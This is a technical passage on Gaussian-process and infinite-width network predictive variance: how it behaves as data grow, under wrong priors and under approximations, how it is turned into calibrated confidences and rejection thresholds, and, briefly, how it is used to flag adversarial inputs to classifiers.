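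| Training inputs | Noise variance | Variance in the plane | Variance out of the plane | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90° | 0 | 0.134 | 0.285 | 2.1 |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.219 | 101 |
| 0°, 90° | 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.291 | 2.1 |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0.222 | 26 |

Without noise, the two extra examples divide the variance in the plane by 62 and the variance out of it by only 1.3, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 100. The data determine the function within their plane but barely constrain how it changes in the perpendicular direction. Even noise-free observations at every point of the circle would leave a variance of about 0.219 at the tilted input, so the four training inputs have already removed nearly all the variance there that data in this plane can remove.

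This growing contrast helps a gate that compares inputs with one another, but a gate with a fixed threshold can get worse. A threshold of 0.25 separates the two test inputs when there are two training examples but passes both when there are four, even though all the new data lie in the plane. The threshold therefore needs to be set again whenever the training set changes.

The ratio is not guaranteed to rise as the training set grows. A noise-free training example at the tilted input would reduce the variance there, and therefore the ratio, to zero. The ratio grows when new data resemble the old data, as they do when sampled from the same source. On MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues saw a related ratio, the normalised variance, rise as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images.

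Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give a bound that depends only on the training data near a test input. For inputs of equal length and a prior variance of 1, suppose that $m$ training examples have a correlation of at least $c \ge 0$ with the test input. Then

$$v(x_*) \le 1 - \frac{c^2}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/m}.$$

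This bound holds because predicting $f(x_*)$ from the average of those $m$ observations, multiplied by the best constant, has at most this expected squared error, and the GP's prediction has no larger an error under its prior. With $c = 0.9$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.26 for one example and 0.20 for ten. It never falls below 0.19, however many examples there are at that distance, so reducing it below 0.19 requires closer examples.

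The variance reaches zero if the number of examples within some radius of the test input grows without limit while the radius shrinks to zero. Lederer and colleagues point out that dense data along a line or curve through the test input are enough, so the examples need not surround it. The test input at 45° lies on such a curve, but the tilted one does not.

### How fast the average variance falls

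A learning curve shows the variance, averaged over test inputs, as a function of the number of training examples. In *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, Sollich and Halees describe two stages for a kernel that falls off with distance. At first, each example reduces the variance in a region around it, and the variance elsewhere stays near its prior value. Noise has little effect at this stage. Once these regions cover the input space, the average variance drops to around the noise variance, and further examples mainly average out the noise.

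The kernel's eigenvalues determine the speed. For a given distribution of inputs, one can write the kernel as

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x'),$$

where the functions $\phi_i$ are uncorrelated with one another over that distribution and have mean square 1. A draw from the prior is a sum of these functions with independent random coefficients, and $\lambda_i$ is the prior variance of the $i$-th coefficient. The average prior variance is the sum of all the eigenvalues. After $n$ examples, Sollich and Halees approximate the average variance $\bar v$ by the solution of

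$$\bar v = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{1 + n\lambda_i/(\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\bar v)}.$$

The data determine a coefficient well once $n\lambda_i$ is large compared with $\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is included because everything still unknown about the function acts like additional noise. In simulations with up to 300 examples, this approximation was closer to the true curve than the known bounds, though it was less accurate when the inputs were not uniformly distributed.

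If the eigenvalues fall like $i^{-r}$, the average variance falls like $n^{-(r-1)}$ while it is well above the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and like $(n/\sigma_\varepsilon^2)^{-(r-1)/r}$ once it is well below. The second rate agrees with exact results, but the first rests mainly on the approximation.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) finds the eigenvalues of ReLU kernels for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The functions $\phi_i$ are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and their degree $k$ corresponds to frequency. The eigenvalues fall like $k^{-d-2}$ at every fixed depth. This exponent comes from a term of order $(1-c)^{3/2}$ in the correlation map, which is caused by the kink in the ReLU. Adding layers increases the term's coefficient in proportion to depth but doesn't change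 the exponent.

The number of harmonics of degree $k$ grows like $k^{d-2}$, so counting eigenvalues one by one gives $r = (d+2)/(d-1)$. The average variance falls like $n^{-3/(d-1)}$ in the first stage and $n^{-3/(d+2)}$ in the second. For each rate, the table gives the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the average variance.

| Input dimensions d | Factor while the variance is far above the noise | Factor once it is far below |
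|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 10 | 20 |
| 784 | 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 7 × 10⁷⁸ |

The last row has as many dimensions as an MNIST image has pixels. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, so the variance for ordinary digits falls far faster than the row shows. The row does apply to attempts to make a gate cover all possible images by collecting more of them. The slow fall in variance in high dimensions is also one reason to apply the kernel to the features of a pre-trained network instead of to pixels.

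Depth still affects the variance, even though shallow and deep kernels share an exponent. The small-angle expansion behind that exponent holds only for angles well below $540/L$ degrees, the angle that deep layers leave between any two inputs. For a kernel with 100 layers, training inputs would have to be much less than 5° apart. Most real inputs are farther apart, and at those distances shallow and deep kernels give the very different variances described in the previous section. With 50,000 MNIST training images, Bietti and Bach measured accuracies between 98.60% and 98.67% for one to four hidden layers. This agrees with their theory, but the results cover only shallow kernels, and accuracy does not measure variance.

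A kernel with one hidden layer and no bias has zero eigenvalues for every odd degree above 1, so any function from this prior is the sum of a linear function and a function that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Once the data determine the linear part, each observation at $x$ also fixes the value at $-x$. The variance can therefore be low for the negative of a training image, even if the negative looks like nothing in the training set. A second hidden layer or a bias in the hidden units removes this effect.

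Learning curves are averages over inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and the eigenvalues also depend on that distribution. An average over the quarter circle, for example, includes no tilted inputs. A steep learning curve is therefore not evidence about the variance at unfamiliar inputs.

### When the prior is wrong

The predictive variance equals the expected squared error at an input if the true function is a draw from the prior and the noise model is right, as Sollich and Halees explain. Otherwise, the two can differ by any factor. Suppose the true function comes from a GP with kernel $\tilde k$, while the predictions use $k$. The prediction is a weighted sum of the targets with weights $a = (K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}k_*$, and its expected squared error is

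$$\tilde k(x_*,x_*) - 2a^\top \tilde k_* + a^\top(\tilde K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)\,a.$$

This expression reduces to $v(x_*)$ when the two kernels agree. They disagree, for example, when the model is linear ($L=0$) and noise-free, with training inputs at 0° and 90°, but the true function comes from the kernel with one hidden layer. At 45°, the linear model has a variance of zero, but its expected squared error is 0.182. With the correct kernel, the variance and the expected squared error would both be 0.134. The calculation needs no labels, so anyone who doubts a kernel can repeat it with a plausible alternative as $\tilde k$.

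More data can worsen the mismatch between the model's error and its predicted standard deviation. Class labels are an important case because they jump at the boundary between classes, while functions drawn from a ReLU prior are continuous. In a noise-free example on the quarter circle, the target is 0 below 45° and 1 above it, and the kernel has one hidden layer. With training inputs at 0° and 90°, the model predicts 0.57 at 45° with a standard deviation of 0.37. With all four training inputs, it predicts 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.047. The true value next to the jump is 0 or 1, so the error is about a half in both cases, but it grows from less than two standard deviations to nearly eleven.

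More training inputs narrow the region in which this happens, so the average error falls, but more slowly than the variance. For noise-free observations at evenly spaced inputs on a circle, the average squared error near a jump falls roughly like $1/n$ and the average variance like $1/n^3$. A variance gate therefore becomes more likely to accept predictions in the region where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

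If the kernel cannot represent the function, adding training examples does not reduce the error to zero. The extreme case is a fully collapsed kernel, which treats the function as a single unknown constant. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a thousand examples reduce the predictive variance to 0.0001 at every input. If the true function has a variance of 0.5 across inputs, the mean squared error stays near 0.5, about 5,000 times the predictive variance.

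Repeated data cause a similar fault because the noise model treats the errors in different labels as independent. Practitioners often enlarge an image dataset with shifted, flipped or recoloured copies that keep the original label. Suppose the kernel hardly distinguishes 20 copies of one image, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The model then computes a posterior variance of about 0.005 at that image. But all 20 labels share one error, so they carry only as much information as a single label, and the variance should be about 0.09.

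Held-out data from independent sources can reveal all these faults. The average of $(t-\mu)^2/s^2$ from the section on hyperparameters should stay near 1 as the training set grows. If it climbs steadily, the variance is shrinking faster than the squared error. A large noise variance can hide the trend.

### Subsets and inducing points

Exact inference needs memory proportional to $n^2$ and computation proportional to $n^3$, so large training sets need an approximation. Most approximations are designed to give a good mean, and they can affect the variance quite differently. Two are shown below for the quarter circle with four training inputs and a noise variance of 0.01. Both use the inputs at 0° and 90° as the basis.

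| Method | Variance in the plane | Variance out of the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, four examples | 0.0086 | 0.222 |
| Exact, only the examples at 0° and 90° | 0.141 | 0.291 |
| Subset of regressors | 0.0029 | 0.0024 |
| Subset of regressors with the missing variance added | 0.137 | 0.288 |

The simplest method is to discard data. For the same kernel and noise, the variance from a subset is never lower than the variance from the full training set, so this method can only overstate uncertainty. It also reduces the contrast between inputs in the plane and outside it, because the subset in the table overstates the variance by a factor of 16 in the plane and 1.3 outside it. Another option is to use the few hundred training examples nearest to each test input. This still gives an upper bound on the full-data variance, and a tighter one at familiar inputs, but it requires a separate small factorisation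 for each test input.

The subset of regressors uses all the data but restricts the function to a weighted sum of $m$ kernel functions, each centred on an inducing point $u_j$. Let $K_{uu}$ be the kernel matrix of the inducing points, $K_{uf}$ their covariances with the training inputs and $k_{u*}$ their covariances with the test input. The variance is then

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,k_{u*}^\top\big(\sigma_\varepsilon^2K_{uu}+K_{uf}K_{uf}^\top\big)^{-1}k_{u*},$$

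and the computation grows only like $m^2n$. The restricted function has just $m$ unknown weights, so a moderate amount of data determines it everywhere, as with the linear model. In the table, the variance at the tilted input is more than 90 times too small, and it is even lower than the variance in the plane. A gate based on it would prefer the unfamiliar input.

Adding the part of the prior variance that the inducing points cannot represent, $k(x_*,x_*) - k_{u*}^\top K_{uu}^{-1}k_{u*}$, restores a high variance far from the inducing points. Common variational methods for inducing points include this term, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The term vanishes near an inducing point, and the remaining variance can be too small there because the method treats training data elsewhere as more informative about the inducing point than they are.

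Another shortcut divides the data into blocks and sets the covariances between blocks to zero. The computation then subtracts each block's full reduction in variance, even if the blocks contain the same information. With noise-free training inputs at 0° and 90° in separate blocks, the computed variance at 45° is $1 - 2\times0.571 = -0.14$. Negative values of this size clearly show that the approximation has failed, but blocks that share less information give a positive variance that is still too low.

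### Iterative solvers and the largest computations

Iterative solvers keep the exact model and solve its linear equations approximately. The usual choice is conjugate gradients, which improves a trial solution step by step. It uses the kernel matrix only to multiply vectors, so each step takes about $n^2$ multiplications. The variance is $v = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top b$, where $b$ solves $(K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I)\,b = k_*$. If the solver starts from zero, the term $k_*^\top b$ approaches its final value from below, so stopping early overestimates the variance, apart from rounding errors.

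Computing the predictive means for ten classes requires solving ten linear systems, whose solutions serve every test input. The variances are harder because each test input requires solving another system, so 10,000 test images require 10,000 more solves. A workable compromise is to compute the mean from all the training data by conjugate gradients and the variance from an exact GP on a subset. The subset variance is an upper bound on the full model's variance, provided both use the same kernel and noise.

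Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) appear to have published the largest computations with kernels of this family, in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. They used up to two million training images for a fully connected ReLU kernel with three hidden layers, and up to five million for a convolutional one. The images were synthetic, drawn from a generative model of CIFAR-10. They stored only half of the matrix for five million images, which took up about 100 terabytes of disk space in double precision.

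They report accuracy and squared error but no test variances, which they say pose additional challenges. They also do not say whether the fully connected kernel was the NNGP or the NTK. The experiments therefore show that the mean can be computed at this scale but give no evidence about the quality of the variance.

The squared error fell as a power of the training set size over four to five orders of magnitude. It fell fastest on held-out synthetic images, more slowly on the real CIFAR-10 test set, and most slowly on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. After training on two million images, the fully connected kernel correctly classified 78.6% of the synthetic images, 69.9% of CIFAR-10 and 54.1% of CIFAR-10.1. As on the quarter circle, more data from one source helped most on inputs from that source.

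Adlam and colleagues also compared conjugate gradients with four approximations, using a ten-layer convolutional NTK and 1.6 million images. The subset of regressors and a related low-rank method, Nyström, were the most accurate of the four, but even with 50,000 inducing points they were much less accurate than conjugate gradients. The subset of regressors also has the most misleading variance of the methods in the table above, so someone who chooses an approximation by test accuracy alone could easily end up with poor uncertainty estimates.

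Rounding also limits the useful size of the training set. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) reports that floating-point precision limits the performance of kernel methods beyond a critical dataset size. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix grows in proportion to $n$, while the smallest eigenvalues shrink until rounding errors exceed them. The usual remedy, adding more noise to the diagonal, raises the variance at familiar inputs and so reduces the contrast with unfamiliar inputs that the extra data were meant to provide.

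### Deciding how many examples to use

The running sums from the Cholesky procedure let the user choose the training set size by measurement. With a few thousand training inputs in random order, one factorisation is enough to plot the median variance against the number of examples, both for ordinary held-out test inputs and for test inputs clearly unlike the training data. Random order avoids the jumps that sorted data, such as all the zeros followed by all the ones, would produce merely because of the sorting.

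More training data does little to improve predictions of individual measurements once the variance at ordinary inputs is well below the noise variance. If it is a tenth of the noise variance, for example, even unlimited data would reduce the total variance of a new measurement by only 9%. A gate depends more on the gap between the variance curves for ordinary and foreign inputs, which may keep widening after that point. If both curves fall together, the foreign inputs are similar to the training data under the kernel. More data of the same kind will not separate the two groups, but a different kernel or different input features might.

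## Turning the variance into a confidence and a rejection rule

A system that acts on a classifier's output needs either a probability that the predicted class is right or a rule for rejecting inputs. GP regression on class labels provides neither directly. It gives each class a Gaussian score whose mean can be below 0 or above 1, and the means need not add up to 1. All classes share one variance, so only the means can indicate which class is in doubt.

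### From scores to probabilities

Let the targets be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At a test input, let $\mu_i$ be the predicted mean for class $i$ and $s^2$ the shared variance. One way to get a confidence is to take the probability that class $i$ would have the highest score if one drew every score from its Gaussian. With independent outputs and a common variance, this is a one-dimensional integral,

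$$p_i = \int \varphi(z)\prod_{j\ne i}\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s}\right)dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A cheaper approximation compares the classes in pairs and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_i \propto \prod_{j\neq i}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\,s}\right).$$

The simplest conversion applies a softmax to the means, $p_i = e^{\mu_i}/\sum_j e^{\mu_j}$, and ignores the variance.

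For two classes with means 0.75 and 0.25, both formulas that use the variance give a confidence of 0.9998 when $s^2=0.01$ and 0.76 when $s^2=0.25$. The softmax gives 0.62 in both cases. With ten classes, the softmax is even less usable as it stands, since it gives a confidence of only 0.23 to a perfect prediction of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

A wrongly scaled kernel does not affect accuracy, but it makes every confidence too high or too low. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which fits a single factor $T$ on validation data. For the conversions that use the variance, it replaces $s^2$ by $Ts^2$, and for the softmax it divides the means by $\sqrt T$. When Adlam and colleagues compared the three conversions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 2020, the two that use the variance were well calibrated without temperature scaling, but the softmax became competitive only with it.

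None of these numbers is the posterior probability of a class under any model, and the difference matters where classes overlap. Suppose that 60% of the labels around some input are A and 40% are B. With plenty of data, the means approach 0.6 and 0.4 and $v$ approaches zero. If $s^2=v$, the confidence in A approaches 1, because A almost certainly has the higher score. Adding the label noise variance, which is 0.24 here, to $s^2$ gives a confidence of 0.61. But the regression model uses one noise variance for all inputs, and if that is 0.24, an input where 95% of the labels agree gets a confidence of only 0.90.

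*Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, 2018) argues against regression on labels because Gaussian noise is the wrong model for a label that is either 0 or 1. With unlimited data the regression would converge to the true class probabilities, but in practice its output needs to be corrected afterwards. A common correction for two classes is Platt scaling, which passes the mean through a sigmoid with a slope and an offset fitted on validation data. Platt scaling does not use the variance, so it cannot lower the confidence at an unfamiliar input unless the mean changes.

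Milios and colleagues propose transforming the labels instead. They give the observed class a pseudo-count of $\alpha = 1+\alpha_\epsilon$ and every other class $\alpha=\alpha_\epsilon$, where $\alpha_\epsilon$ is small, and then run ordinary GP regression with targets and noise variances

$$\tilde y = \log\alpha - \tfrac12\tilde\sigma^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \log(1+1/\alpha).$$

For $\alpha_\epsilon=0.01$, the observed class gets a target of −0.33 with noise variance 0.69, and the others get −6.9 with noise variance 4.6, so the predictive variance now differs between classes. With a prior variance of 1 and one training example, the variance at that example is 0.41 for its own class and 0.82 for the others. Each class needs a separate factorisation. A softmax over samples from the posterior then gives the probabilities. Milios and colleagues report essentially the same accuracy and uncertainty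 as full GP classification with much less computation, although they used a squared-exponential kernel, not a ReLU kernel. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) compares several ways of choosing the Gaussian. For small $\alpha$, the choice described here and a variational one looked reasonable by eye, while others had too large a variance or put probability in the wrong place.

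### A softmax likelihood

The more principled approach treats the GP's outputs as inputs to a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier. Each class has a latent function $f_c$ with the NNGP prior, and the label at $x$ has probabilities $\text{softmax}(f(x))$. Write $F$ for the latent values at the training inputs. Their posterior is

$$p(F\mid y) \propto \mathcal N(F;0,K)\prod_{i}\text{softmax}(F_i)_{y_i},$$

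which is not Gaussian and has no closed form, so one has to sample from it. Adlam and colleagues used elliptical slice sampling. Each step draws a new set of latent values from the prior and moves along an ellipse through the current and the new values, until it reaches a point whose likelihood exceeds a random level below the current one. For each sample of $F$, GP regression gives a Gaussian at the test input, and averaging the softmax over draws from these Gaussians gives the class probabilities.

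The variance also changes character. If $v_0$ is the noise-free regression variance, the latent variance for class $c$ is

$$\text{Var}[f_c(x_*)] = v_0(x_*) + \text{Var}_F\big[k_*^\top K^{-1}F_c\big].$$

The second term depends on the labels and differs between classes, so the softmax model can assign one class more uncertainty than the others. But the computation is heavy, because with 45,000 training images and ten classes, each sample of $F$ contains 450,000 numbers.

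If some method already provides a Gaussian for each input of the softmax, sampling at test time may be unnecessary. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the softmax by a sigmoid $\rho$ for each class and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$p_c \propto \rho\!\left(\frac{\mu_c}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_c^2/8}}\right).$$

The analogous shortcut for a softmax is $p_c\propto\exp(\mu_c+\sigma_c^2/2)$. It is useless for a GP whose classes share the same variance, because the factor $\exp(\sigma_c^2/2)$ cancels and the variance has no effect on the probabilities. In the sigmoid version, the variance still affects the probabilities.

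### Measures of calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. On a balanced ten-class test set, a model that always predicts 10% for every class has an ECE of zero. The Brier score is the average over test inputs of $\sum_c(p_c-t_c)^2$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. It penalises such a model with a score of 0.9, which is a convenient baseline for guessing among ten classes.

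### The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10

Adlam and colleagues tested the softmax model with two kernels, one from a fully connected network and one from a convolutional network without pooling. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 5,000 for validation. The hyperparameter search covered one to five layers for the fully connected kernel, one or two for the convolutional kernel, and overall kernel scales from 0.01 to 100. It also included erf, a smooth S-shaped activation, so the results are not specific to ReLU.

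They compared each GP with a finite network that had the same depth, activation and initial variances. For the network, they separately tuned only the learning rate, training time and width (up to 512 units). The test sets were CIFAR-10, the same images with five intensities of artificial fog, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

| Test images | Measure | Fully connected network | Fully connected GP | Convolutional network | Convolutional GP |
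|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.711 | 0.629 | 0.685 | 0.519 |
| Densest fog | Accuracy | 24.1% | 25.1% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Densest fog | ECE | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Densest fog | Brier score | 0.961 | 0.847 | 1.052 | 0.846 |
| SVHN | Mean confidence | 0.537 | 0.335 | 0.718 | 0.463 |

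In the densest fog, both networks have a worse Brier score than uniform guessing, while both GPs have a slightly better one. When Adlam and colleagues tuned every setting of the convolutional network separately, it became more accurate than the GP, at 63.2%, but its ECE was still 0.265. They conclude that gradient training, not the prior, is partly responsible for the networks' poor calibration.

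The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks because they had no temperature scaling, whereas the GP's kernel scale, which has a similar effect on confidence, was chosen by validation likelihood. All the accuracies are also low compared with the roughly 94% that a stronger convolutional network reached in the same paper.

The SVHN figures are limited evidence that the GP recognises foreign images, because much of its lower confidence on SVHN reflects lower confidence everywhere. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so the convolutional GP's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 lies between 0.58 and 0.64, and it drops by 0.12 to 0.18 on SVHN. The network's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.86, so its drop is at most 0.14. The GP may therefore separate the two sets little better than the network does.

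Regression on labels, with the probability of the highest score as the confidence, was also well calibrated on corrupted inputs. Across all types and intensities of corruption, the convolutional kernel had a median ECE of 0.046 and a median accuracy of 65.9%. Under severe corruption, it had a better ECE and Brier score than every method in an earlier benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, including ensembles of networks. The fully connected kernel did about as well as a standard squared-exponential kernel (ECE 0.039 against 0.052, accuracy 56.1% against 56.6%), so the good calibration does not seem to depend on a neural network prior.

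The eight small regression datasets involve no conversion to probabilities. On five of them, the NNGP matched or beat the root-mean-square error of a squared-exponential GP, an ensemble, dropout and an approximate Bayesian network. It had the best likelihood on only two, so accurate means again came with less reliable variances.

### A kernel on pre-trained features

An NNGP on pixels is far less accurate than a good trained network. A practical compromise is to remove the last layers of a pre-trained network and use the remaining network $g$ to compute features for the GP, so the kernel becomes $k(g(x),g(x'))$. Adlam and colleagues did this with EfficientNet-B3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and fitted the GP to CIFAR-10. The table shows results over all corruptions. The alternatives were trained on the same fixed features.

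| Last layers | Median ECE | 75th percentile of ECE | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.160 | 0.247 | 80.2% |
| Trained network, temperature scaling | 0.030 | 0.092 | 80.2% |
| Ensemble | 0.154 | 0.243 | 81.2% |
| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.079 | 81.3% |
| NNGP | 0.025 | 0.044 | 81.3% |
| NNGP, 1,000 training images | 0.062 | 0.104 | 75.8% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, accounts for most of the improvement in the median. The GP's advantage appears under the corruptions that are hardest to calibrate for. That advantage shrinks further when the whole network is retrained on CIFAR-10, where the plain network had a lower median ECE (0.015) than the GP on its features (0.022). A squared-exponential kernel on the EfficientNet features gave benefits very similar to those of the NNGP kernel.

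The method's weakness is the pre-trained network $g$. If $g$ maps an unfamiliar image to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the variance will be low for any choice of kernel, $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ or depth.

Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, applied a last-layer kernel to four large weather models. Their kernel is the inner product of the features, which corresponds to $L=0$, so enough data can drive its variance to zero everywhere. They call this variance collapse and recommend checking that the data remove less than 90% of the prior variance. The 90% limit comes from their experiments and may not hold for other features.

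The raw variances ranked the forecasts by uncertainty but were typically too small. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes typically contained far fewer, for example 50%, until Miñoza and colleagues scaled them by a factor fitted on held-out data. After scaling, most of the intervals were 31–37% narrower than those from split conformal prediction, which in its standard form gives every forecast an interval of the same width.

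### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Adlam and colleagues noted that they had not compared against stronger baselines that appeared while they were preparing their paper. More recent work has mostly moved to Gaussian approximations around a trained finite network. Mucsányi and colleagues tested three such methods on ImageNet. The best calibrated was a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior of the last layer's weights. With sigmoid outputs, its ECE was 0.010 when they used the formula and 0.015 when they drew 1,000 samples instead.

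In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) replace a trained network with its linear approximation around the final weights, then perturb the weights at random and retrain the linear model several times. For squared error, the spread of the retrained models' predictions approximates the posterior of a GP with the network's NTK. The theory does not cover the cross-entropy loss used in their classification experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the method took 89 seconds and had an ECE of 0.005, compared with 1,587 seconds and 0.013 for an ensemble.

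Neither comparison includes an infinite-width NNGP, so how it ranks among current methods is unknown. It is clearly no longer the only well-calibrated method. But *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration without eliminating it, and that Bayesian methods still require too much computation to be widely adopted.

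### Why a calibrated model can miss dangerous inputs

ECE weights every kind of input by how often it occurs in the test set. If 10 of 10,000 test inputs are dangerous, and the model is wrong about all of them with 99% confidence, they add at most 0.001 to the ECE. Even within one confidence level, calibration constrains only the total number of errors. If 1,000 predictions have 95% confidence and 50 are wrong, they are perfectly calibrated, even if the model mistook a pedestrian for a shadow in all 50 cases.

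Detection depends on how well uncertainty ranks inputs, which is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means no separation. The Laplace model with an ECE of 0.010 on ImageNet had an AUROC of only 0.64 for mildly corrupted images. If the scores in both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that rejects 1% of ordinary images would reject about 3% of the corrupted ones. Mild corruption often leaves a prediction correct, so some of these images should be accepted, but the ECE doesn't indicate how many the threshold would reject.

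In the Fashion-MNIST experiments of Wilson and colleagues, a single trained network had nearly the same ECE as their method (0.006 versus 0.005) but a lower AUROC (0.84 versus 0.90). Under the same Gaussian assumption, a 1% threshold would catch 18% of foreign images with the network and 32% with the method. Wilson and colleagues also argue that a softmax probability is a prediction, not an uncertainty, and propose measuring how much the highest probability varies across their retrained models.

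Temperature scaling can make the average confidence match accuracy, but like any change of scale, it leaves the order of the variances unchanged. A rule that rejects a fixed share of inputs, those with the highest variance, therefore still accepts the same dangerous inputs.

### Setting a rejection threshold

A rejection rule uses only the order of the variances, so there is no need to convert them to probabilities. Suppose we have 10,000 held-out inputs, and people can check 1% of the ordinary inputs that arrive.

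1. Choose held-out inputs that resemble those expected in use and played no part in training or tuning. They must not be near-copies of training inputs, such as frames from the same video. Near-copies have unusually low variances, which makes the threshold too low and causes more false alarms in use.
2. Compute $v$ for all 10,000 inputs and sort the values. Set the threshold at the 101st largest, so that 100 inputs lie above it.
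3. Count the errors among the accepted inputs, and repeat the count for other thresholds.
4. Keep the threshold fixed and repeat the measurement on shifted data, such as blurred or darkened copies, images from another camera, and each kind of input known to be dangerous.

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the rule rejects. With 10,000 held-out inputs, its true value is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 500 inputs and five above the threshold, it could be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. These ranges hold even if the kernel is badly wrong, provided future ordinary inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

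For step 3, suppose the model makes 500 errors on the 10,000 inputs. The counts below are invented to show the calculation.

| Share accepted | Inputs accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 460 | 4.6% |
| 95% | 9,500 | 330 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 225 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |

Random rejection would leave the error rate at 5.0% in every row, so a flat curve means the variance contains no information about errors. At 99% acceptance, the best possible rule would reject 100 inputs, all of them errors, and leave an error rate of 4.0%. An application that needs an error rate of 1% would therefore have to reject more than 1% of these inputs.

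The same curve is also worth drawing for rejection by low confidence. An input halfway between two well-sampled classes has a low variance but a confidence near one half, and only the confidence rule rejects it. Using both rules, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

For step 4, suppose the model misclassifies 3,000 of 10,000 blurred images, and the variance threshold rejects 800 images, including 400 of the misclassified ones. The rule now rejects eight times as many inputs as before, but 2,600 errors remain among the 9,200 accepted images, an error rate of 28%. The rejected share alone would make the rule look effective, so it should always appear next to the error rate among accepted inputs.

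Most alarms are also false when dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are dangerous, and the rule rejects 80 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the rejected inputs are dangerous, and 20 dangerous inputs still pass.

Once the rule is in use, counting rejections can help detect changes in the inputs without labels. The rule should reject about 100 of 10,000 new ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14 that includes the uncertainty in the threshold. A count of 200 almost certainly means that the inputs have changed. A count near 100 is weaker evidence that they have not, because the kernel may not respond to the change. An attacker who knows the threshold can also look for harmful inputs below it.

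## Using the variance to flag adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A simple defence with a GP is to compute the predictive variance of every input and reject those whose variance exceeds a threshold. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) list this kind of detection among the attractions of probabilistic models, but add that few researchers have studied how such models behave under attack.

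The defence works only if the changes that fool the model also raise the variance above that of most ordinary inputs. The GP formulas do not guarantee this, because the variance does not depend on the labels, which determine where the predicted class changes. An input can therefore cross the class boundary while staying close to the training data.

### Tests with a distance-based kernel

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested the defence on GP classifiers with a squared-exponential kernel, which depends only on the distance between two inputs. They used four two-class tasks: malicious against harmless PDF files, spam against other email, and the handwritten digits 3 against 8 and 1 against 9. For each task they found the intervals containing 95% of the latent means and 95% of the latent variances of ordinary test inputs, and rejected any input whose mean or variance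 fell outside its interval.

The table gives the percentage of inputs this rule rejected. In the three middle columns, the attack targeted the GP itself. For the last column, Grosse and colleagues attacked a neural network trained to imitate another GP-based model, then passed the altered inputs to the GP. They did not run that attack on the malware data.

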